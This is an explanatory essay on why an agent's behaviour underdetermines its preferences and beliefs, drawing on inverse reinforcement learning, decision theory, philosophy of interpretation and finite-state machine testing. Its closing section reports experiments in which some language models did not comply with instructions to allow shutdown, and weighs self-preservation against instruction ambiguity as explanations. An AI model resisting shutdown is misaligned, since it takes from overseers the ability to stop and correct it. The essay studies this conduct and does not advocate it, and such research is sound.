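The second stage argues that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, with three arguments:

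- A reasonable pair has to state the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods. It isn't enough to know that this happens. The pair has to imply how strongly, and why more for chocolate than for wine.
- Much of this isn't in the behaviour. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and for one person with the order of the questions, so a particular pair contains choices that π doesn't determine.
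- Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way of getting from behaviour to preferences, and haven't found one.

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the first stage but objected to the second. He pointed out that none of the three arguments rules out the reasonable pair being the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Perhaps the shortest program for π first works out the reasonable planner and reward, then applies the planner to the reward. In that case, programs for the three pairs in the table would all be slightly longer, because those pairs are built from π. The reasonable pair would be very complex, but so would anything else that generates human behaviour.

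He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the world by laws and initial conditions. We could instead explain it by empty initial conditions and the law "this history happens", and that pair is at most slightly longer than the best pair. The true laws and conditions are complex, they contain information about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody has found them all yet. If these are reasons to doubt that simplicity can lead us to human preferences, they seem equally good reasons to doubt that it can lead us to the laws of physics.

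To judge who is right, suppose the shortest program for the passenger's behaviour has a million bits, and turning its output into one of the pairs in the table takes 40 more. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the million-bit program contains the reasonable pair, that pair is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times more probable than the one from the table. A pair that is only "slightly more complex" can therefore be far less probable, and here the first stage shows less than it seems to. But if the reasonable pair takes 1,000 bits more than the behaviour alone, it is less probable by a factor of 2⁹⁶⁰.

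So the dispute depends on whether the shortest program for the behaviour contains the reasonable pair. A defender of the conjecture can argue that the pair also determines how far each choice falls short of what the passenger wants. If no short program can calculate this from her behaviour, the pair must be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether such a program exists. Armstrong, replying to Kokotajlo, noted that identifying the pair takes little information beyond the behaviour itself if few programs of the pair's length or less generate that behaviour. With 1,000 such programs, for example, ten extra bits are enough.

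The shortest program, though, seems unlikely to be divided into a planner and a reward. It might simulate her nerve cells, for example, with no part that we could label as her reward. Someone would then have to decide how to divide it, and those decisions would take extra bits to specify. Kokotajlo suspected for similar reasons that simplicity is not enough, but he denied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it.

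His comparison with physics works less well against the reversed pair (−p, −R). He replied that every theory has a counterpart with two needless negations, and that we don't usually worry about them. But neither pair has to be the one with the needless negations. If the planner looks for the highest number in a list of rewards, we can make it look for the lowest and reverse the sign of every number, and the program hardly changes in length. Physicists can similarly swap the names "positive" and "negative" for electric charges, and it doesn't matter because they use laws and conditions together to make predictions. But the observer of the passenger wants to take the reward out of the pair and act on it, and a program that did so with −R would put her on the slowest train it could find.

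Asking her what she wants doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because her answer is also behaviour, and π already includes it. An anti-rational agent who wanted to tell the truth would lie, so the reversed pair can also explain her saying that she wants to get home. To use her statement as evidence about her reward, we have to assume that she speaks sincerely and competently, which is an assumption about her planner.

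Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what others want. Ruling out the three pairs in the table by hand would not be enough, because countless variations would remain, such as a planner that is indifferent except on Tuesdays.

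### Trading beliefs against desires

Even if we assume that the agent is perfectly rational, another ambiguity appears when it is uncertain about the world. Suppose the passenger takes a train only if its expected utility is higher than that of the bus, where the expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here are two descriptions of her:

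| | Connection on time | Connection late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description:** probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of the train | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Utility of the bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Second description:** probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Utility of the train | 16 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Utility of the bus | 12 | 4 | 6 |

The second description halves the probability that the connection is on time and doubles every utility in that column. It multiplies the probability that the connection is late by 3/2 and the utilities in that column by 2/3. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so the expected utilities do too, and this would hold for any other option we added. The two descriptions differ on whether she expects the connection to be late, and no choice between such options can show which is right.

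Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In general, let p(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, and u(s, x) the utility of option x in that state. For any other probabilities q(s) that are zero only where p(s) is, we can set

v(s, x) = u(s, x) · p(s) / q(s)

wherever q(s) is not zero, and then the sum of q(s)·v(s, x) equals the sum of p(s)·u(s, x). If changing what the agent would get in some state changes its choice, the observer can tell that the agent considers that state possible, but not how likely it considers it. Choices alone can't even show that the agent considers a state impossible. It may consider the state possible and not care which option it has there.

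Most people would prefer the first description. The bus doesn't depend on the connection, so it seems odd for the ride to be worth 12 if the connecting train is on time and 4 if it isn't. Decision theorists usually assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, and they then get a single set of probabilities. But we can't learn from the agent's choices which prizes this is true of.

Suppose someone doesn't mind whether she gets a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it stays dry, and the sums are small enough for utility to be proportional to the amount. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she considers rain and dry weather equally likely. Now suppose a dollar will buy three euros if it rains and one euro if it stays dry. Then she also doesn't mind whether she gets three euros if it rains or one euro if it stays dry. If a euro is worth the same to her in both cases,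 she gives rain a probability of only 0.25. Because the exchange rate depends on the weather, these assumptions can't both be true, but her bets are consistent with either one.

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind propose a way to derive probabilities and utilities together without assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. They use both the agent's actual preferences and those she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and require the two sets to be consistent. We might ask the passenger to suppose that the connection is as likely to be on time as late. Under the first description she would still take the bus, by 6 to 5.5. Under the second she would take the train, by 9 to 8. Her answer would distinguish the two descriptions, but the observer has to trust that she can set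 aside her own view of the odds and that the outcomes are worth as much to her in the imagined case as in the real one.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

Until now we have assumed that the agent has one true state, which the observer has to find. This is fairly easy to accept for the belief states in the earlier sections. Any two of the passenger's 64 possible states differ in how she would respond to some input, so there can be a fact about which one she is in even if nobody ever tests it. But the two descriptions of her probabilities and utilities imply that she would make the same choices, as do a reward and its reverse. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases there is no fact about which description is true.

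W. V. Quine argued for a similar conclusion about language in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help either, because the linguist can translate the speakers' phrase as "is the same as" or "belongs with", and so fit the answers to either translation of "gavagai". A change in how the linguist translates the phrase makes up for a change in how they translate "gavagai", just as the utilities made up for the probabilities. Quine held that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

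He thought this was different from physics, where the evidence also leaves room for several theories. Even if we settled on a complete physical theory and knew every physical fact about the speakers, he argued, several translations would still be possible. If the same is true of preferences, that is another reason not to rely on Kokotajlo's comparison, because even the best account of the passenger's body would not settle how to divide her behaviour into wanting and planning.

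David Lewis was more optimistic. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. He answers that an interpretation has to satisfy certain principles. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should make sense for someone with his life and evidence.

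These principles would exclude the anti-rational planner, so they serve the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. But Lewis takes them to be part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", not guesses about a hidden fact that might turn out false. On his view, if we said that a passenger wanted above all to stay at the station, though her every action took her home, we would be misusing the word "wanted", not describing someone with an unusual planner. Lewis knew he couldn't prove that the principles leave only one interpretation. He said that if someone showed him two that satisfied them all perfectly and differed in more than fine details, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

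That is more a statement of belief than an argument, though it is convincing for the reversed reward. It is harder to see which principle we could use to choose between dollars and euros.

Lyle Zynda (2000) raised a related problem for the idea that people's degrees of belief are probabilities. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules chooses as if to maximise expected utility with some probability function p. Zynda pointed out that we can describe the same person by another function, b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. If the connection is as likely to be on time as late, b gives each possibility 5.5. These add up to 11, but b gives only 10 to the certainty that one or the other will happen, so b breaks the laws of probability. If the decision rule now subtracts 1 from b and divides by 9 before multiplying by the utility, every choice stays the same.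 So choosing as if one's degrees of belief were probabilities doesn't show that they are.

Since b and p always agree on which of two things she considers more likely, there is some truth in the reply that b is only p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale. The two descriptions of the passenger disagree even about which is more likely, so they are a bigger problem for someone who believes in a single true state. But Zynda's example still shows that "she believes this twice as strongly as that" may depend on the decision rule we assume. A probability of 0.5 is twice 0.25, but the corresponding values of b are 5.5 and 3.25, and 5.5 is less than twice 3.25.

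A third position is that the choice depends on our purpose. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares attributing preferences to someone with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. According to the essay, we attribute preferences to people for a different reason: to find out what would satisfy them. That explains why an account could predict the passenger perfectly and still be no use to someone who wanted to help her. But it doesn't explain what makes one way of helping her the right one, if nothing about her does.

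Those who believe in a true state can point out that choices aren't the only facts about an agent. Suppose someone writes two travel programs, one that stores the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and another that stores 0.25 and 0.75, with utilities chosen so that both programs always make the same choices. Anyone who reads the code can see the difference, so there can be a fact about which numbers an agent uses even when behaviour doesn't reveal it. Whether people have anything comparable in their heads is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between parts of the hidden state. For example, a brain might keep a separate record of how likely it is to rain, but not of how much a dollar is worth in the rain.

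## Observations that tell explanations apart

An observer who can't look inside an agent can still choose inputs to test it. The travel program decides what to tell the passenger next, so it can choose a message to which rival explanations predict different responses. Nittka and Booth assume a passive observer and call the search for the most revealing setting "another interesting topic which we do not pursue". The results below on chosen inputs follow from the definition of f and don't come from their papers.

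### Choosing a message

The passenger hears that the 9:40 is not running (p) and believes that she will miss her connection (q). Two of the states that explain this are [(p → q), ⊤] and [(), p → q]. Both imply the belief trace (p → q, p ∧ q), and they differ only on whether she would ever give up p → q. The program can find out by telling her p ∧ ¬q, meaning that the 9:40 is not running but she will make her connection. She accepts this if her core is ⊤, but if her core is p → q, she rejects it and still believes p ∧ q.

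The message ¬q would also tell the two cores apart, provided the program finds out what she then believes about the 9:40. She accepts ¬q with either core, but with ⊤ she still believes that the 9:40 is not running, while with p → q she has to conclude that it is running. The message ¬p would not tell them apart, because with either core she would believe it and have no view on her connection.

The message ¬p is the better choice when the goal is to limit how many explanations can remain. Suppose the program can read everything she believes after its message. Her possible responses to p ∧ ¬q divide the 64 states that explain her record into groups of 42, 20 and 2, and her responses to ¬p divide them into groups of 28, 26, 8 and 2. So ¬p never leaves more than 28 explanations, although it can't separate the two we started with.

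### What a message destroys

Each message also changes the agent. Once the passenger has heard p, it takes priority over everything in her initial sequence. If her core allows a world where p is true and another where p is false, then p or some later input will always determine which she ranks higher, so her initial ranking of the two no longer affects anything she does.

The program can still find out which of the 14 possible states she is in now, using a method described below. Suppose it learns that her core is ⊤ and that she finds the two worlds where the 9:40 is running equally plausible. Five of the 64 initial states lead to this state. In one of them, she believed before the message that the 9:40 was running. In another, she believed only p → q. In the other three, she already believed that the 9:40 was not running and that she would miss her connection. No later message can distinguish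 these five. In other cases, between 1 and 13 initial states remain possible.

The loss doesn't matter for prediction, since the five states now lead to the same behaviour, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what she believed before the program spoke, as a court might. The program should have asked her first. In the theory, reading an agent's beliefs adds nothing to its sequence, but a real question can give the agent new information. For example, she would learn p from "Did you know that the 9:40 isn't running?"

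### Asking in the right order

An observer who starts before the first input, chooses every input and can read the agent's complete beliefs each time can avoid the loss altogether:

1. Read the agent's initial beliefs. The worlds where they are true are the ones it ranks highest.
2. Tell the agent that none of these worlds is the real one. If it accepts this, its new beliefs show the next level of its ranking.
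3. Repeat this, each time excluding every world that has come up so far.
4. Stop when the agent rejects an input or when no worlds are left.

Suppose the passenger's initial state is [(¬q, ¬p), p → q], where p means that the 9:40 doesn't run and q means that she misses her connection. She expects the 9:40 to run and expects to make her connection, but she is certain that she will miss the connection if the 9:40 doesn't run.

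| Input | Her beliefs afterwards | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | ¬p ∧ ¬q | This world ranks highest |
| p ∨ q | ¬p ∧ q | This world comes next |
| p | p ∧ q | This world comes third |
| p ∧ ¬q | p ∧ q | She rejects the input, so her core excludes p ∧ ¬q |

Each input separates only the worlds that have already come up from those that haven't, and the observer already knows that the first group ranks higher. The order among the remaining worlds doesn't change. When the agent rejects an input, its core must exclude every remaining world. With n worlds, the observer therefore learns the core and the whole ranking after at most n − 1 inputs, which is 3 for two variables and 1,023 for ten.

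The observer can't write the inputs down in advance, though, because any fixed list fails for some agents. Let φ be the first input on the list that is true in some worlds and false in others. With two or more variables, at least two worlds, y and z, lie on the same side of φ. Let x be a world on the other side. Now take one agent that ranks y first, x second and z third, and another that ranks y first, z second and x third. Both have the core ⊤ and rank any other worlds below these three in the same order. They start with the same beliefs and respond to φ in the same way, and afterwards they no longer differ in how they order x and z, which was the only difference between them.

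By the end of the procedure, the agent believes in the worlds it originally found least plausible. The observer now knows the original ranking and can restore it by sending more inputs. For the passenger in the table, these are ¬p and then ¬p ∧ ¬q. A real passenger would have stopped listening long before this point because the program keeps contradicting itself, but an agent that uses f always gives the newest message priority.

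### Machines that hide their starting state

Not every agent can be questioned this carefully. In 1956 Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, which respond to each input by producing an output and moving to another state. The observer knows exactly how the machine works but not which state it started in. Moore proved that there is a machine for which an observer can tell any two of its states apart by experiment, but no single experiment is guaranteed to reveal the starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Testing whether the machine started in one state changes the state it is in now, so the observer can no longer find out whether it started in another.

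In *Computational universes*, Svozil gives what he considers arguably the simplest example. We can picture it as a box with three states, three buttons and a lamp. Pressing button 1 lights the lamp if the box is in state 1, and leaves the box in state 1 either way. Buttons 2 and 3 do the same for their own states. An observer who knows that the box started in state 1 or 2 can find out which by pressing button 1. But if the box could have started in any of the three states and the lamp stays dark when button 1 is pressed, the box is now in state 1, and the observer can no longer find out whether it started in state 2 or 3.

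An agent that uses f is such a machine too. With two variables, it has 149 states, and its beliefs are its output. It doesn't hide its starting state, because f keeps the order of any two worlds that an input doesn't separate.

Moore's result does apply to agents that use full meet revision, which leaves at most two levels in the ranking after each input. Suppose such an agent has two variables and no core beliefs, it ranks its four worlds strictly, and the observer already knows which one is at the top. Only one input is useful, because the rest of the ranking disappears after it. That input would have to exclude the second world to show the order of the last two, but include it to show which world is second, so the observer can't learn both.

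*Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) explains that a fixed sequence of inputs can identify the starting state of some machines without redundant states. Others require an adaptive experiment, in which each input depends on the earlier outputs, and for the rest neither method works. Identifying the starting state of an agent that uses f requires an adaptive experiment. However, for every machine without redundant states, some fixed sequence of inputs reveals the state it ends up in. For example, the program can work out the passenger's present state even when it is too late to recover her initial one.

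It can be hard to find out whether any experiment will reveal a system's starting state. Yannakakis writes in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that a computer can quickly decide this for adaptive experiments. For fixed sequences of inputs, the question is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for problems of that kind is fast in every case.

### What identical copies allow

The difficulty with the box disappears if the observer has two boxes that started in the same state. The observer presses button 1 on one box and button 2 on the other. If both lamps stay dark, the boxes started in state 3. Svozil notes that Moore distinguished experiments on a single machine from those on any number of identical copies, where the observer can throw away a used copy and take a fresh one. A reliable reset button would also work, as would undoing an experiment while keeping the notes, a possibility Svozil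 discusses in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*.

Unlike people, programs can be copied. Nittka and Booth mention identical software agents in different situations, and say that their method can be modified to look for one initial state that explains several records at once.

With copies of an agent that uses f, the observer can fix all the inputs in advance. Each copy gets one input, and the observer then reads its complete beliefs:

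- For each world, tell one copy that this is the real world. The copy accepts this exactly when the core allows that world.
- For each pair of worlds, tell one copy that the real world is one of the two. If the core allows both, the copy's beliefs show which ranks higher or that they tie.

The core and the order of every two allowed worlds fix the agent's state up to behaviour. The number of tests is

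n + n(n − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2,

which is 10 for two variables and 524,800 for ten.

If each copy gets only one input and the observer has to fix the list of tests in advance, every test on the list is needed. Suppose the core is ⊤ and the agent ranks two worlds below all the others. Any input that is true in one or more of the other worlds will lead the agent to believe in the best of those, so only the input that is true in exactly the two low-ranked worlds can show their order. Similarly, only the input that is true in a given world and no other can show whether the core excludes that world or the agent merely ranks it last.

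The list is much longer than the 1,023 inputs that a single agent would need at most, but the observer can run all the tests at the same time. Copies are also the only remedy if an experiment has begun badly. If the passenger were a program, the observer could start a fresh copy of her and ask about her beliefs before mentioning the 9:40.

### When the observer doesn't know the machine

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent works. Moore's second theorem, quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), applies when the observer doesn't. According to the theorem, for any machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would differ from it in some further experiment. This is true even if the observer experiments on several copies of the machine.

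A machine may have states that the experiment never reached. Suppose the passenger follows f until the program has contradicted itself three times, and from then on she rejects everything it says. If the program contradicts itself fewer than three times during the observer's tests, they will all support f. Fields says that observations can set a lower limit on the number of a system's states, but not an upper one. He adds that scientists may still assume a particular model and test it further, but they can't treat it as complete.

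If the observer knows an upper limit on the number of states, the observer can identify the machine, but this may take a very long time. Yannakakis gives the example of a machine that works like a combination lock and does something new only after one particular sequence of inputs. With d possible inputs and n states, there are dⁿ⁻¹ combinations to try. With ten inputs and seven states, there are a million.

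### Watching preferences in several environments

An observer who wants to know what an agent prefers can change its surroundings instead of sending it messages. In the earlier example, the passenger values the bus at 7 and the train at 6.3. If she is perfectly rational, her choice shows only that she prefers the bus. But if the observer can raise the bus fare and knows how much she dislikes paying, they can look for the increase that makes her switch to the train, which is worth 0.7 here. If each choice halves the range in which that increase could lie, ten choices narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01.

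Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that comes from how we write a reward down from ambiguity that comes from too few experiments. Doubling every reward, for example, changes how the reward is written but not how the agent behaves. Nobody can remove this first kind of ambiguity, but they argue that it is in some ways superficial. An observer can remove the second kind by choosing the right environments, and in one of the settings they study, a small number of environments is enough.

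Different surroundings can also distinguish the passenger's original reward from the shaped one. She got −2 for getting on the bus under the original reward and −15 under the shaped one, and both favoured the bus over the train by 0.7. Now suppose that today's bus only goes round to the platform, where she can catch the train, and that her reward for getting on a bus doesn't depend on where it goes.

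| | Bus to the platform, then train | Walk to the platform, then train | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −2 + 0.9·7 = 4.3 | 0 + 0.9·7 = 6.3 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | −15 − 0.9·3 = −17.7 | 5 − 0.9·3 = 2.3 | −20 |

If she chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), she takes this bus about one time in eight under the original reward and almost never under the shaped one. Watching her for a few days would probably show which reward to discard. The theorem by Cao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, generalises this.

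More interaction with the agent in the same environment doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) discuss a proposal in which a person and a machine act together, so that the person can clear up the machine's uncertainty about what she wants. They object that the ambiguity remains as long as there is only one task, and suggest combining the proposal with several tasks. But as we saw, even several tasks don't help if the observer doesn't know the agent's planner.

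### A disputed case: language models and shutdown

In a dispute that began in 2025, AI researchers changed the input to language models to compare two explanations of their behaviour. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had given models a simple task and told them to allow a shutdown if one was announced. Some did not comply. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation, while others thought the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

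If a model resists shutdown because its instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should stop the resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports this result for the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stopped resisting once the prompt said that complying with the shutdown took priority. The researchers also read the model's written reasoning and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as the main goal.

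Palisade's results were less clear-cut. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes several versions of the instruction, the strongest of which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording made failures less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often didn't comply. Palisade's much larger follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Results varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and neither explanation obviously predicts it.

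*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such experiments can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe.

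The Gemini result is good evidence against a drive to survive that overrides every instruction, at least in that model and setting. It is weaker evidence against a survival tendency that gives way to an explicit order. A third explanation is that almost any goal can lead to resistance, because a system that has been shut down can't finish its task. Clarifying the instructions can't distinguish this explanation from ambiguity, since it also changes which goal comes first. A better test would be to give a model a goal through training instead of the prompt, then check whether the model complies with a shutdown instruction when no other instruction conflicts with it.
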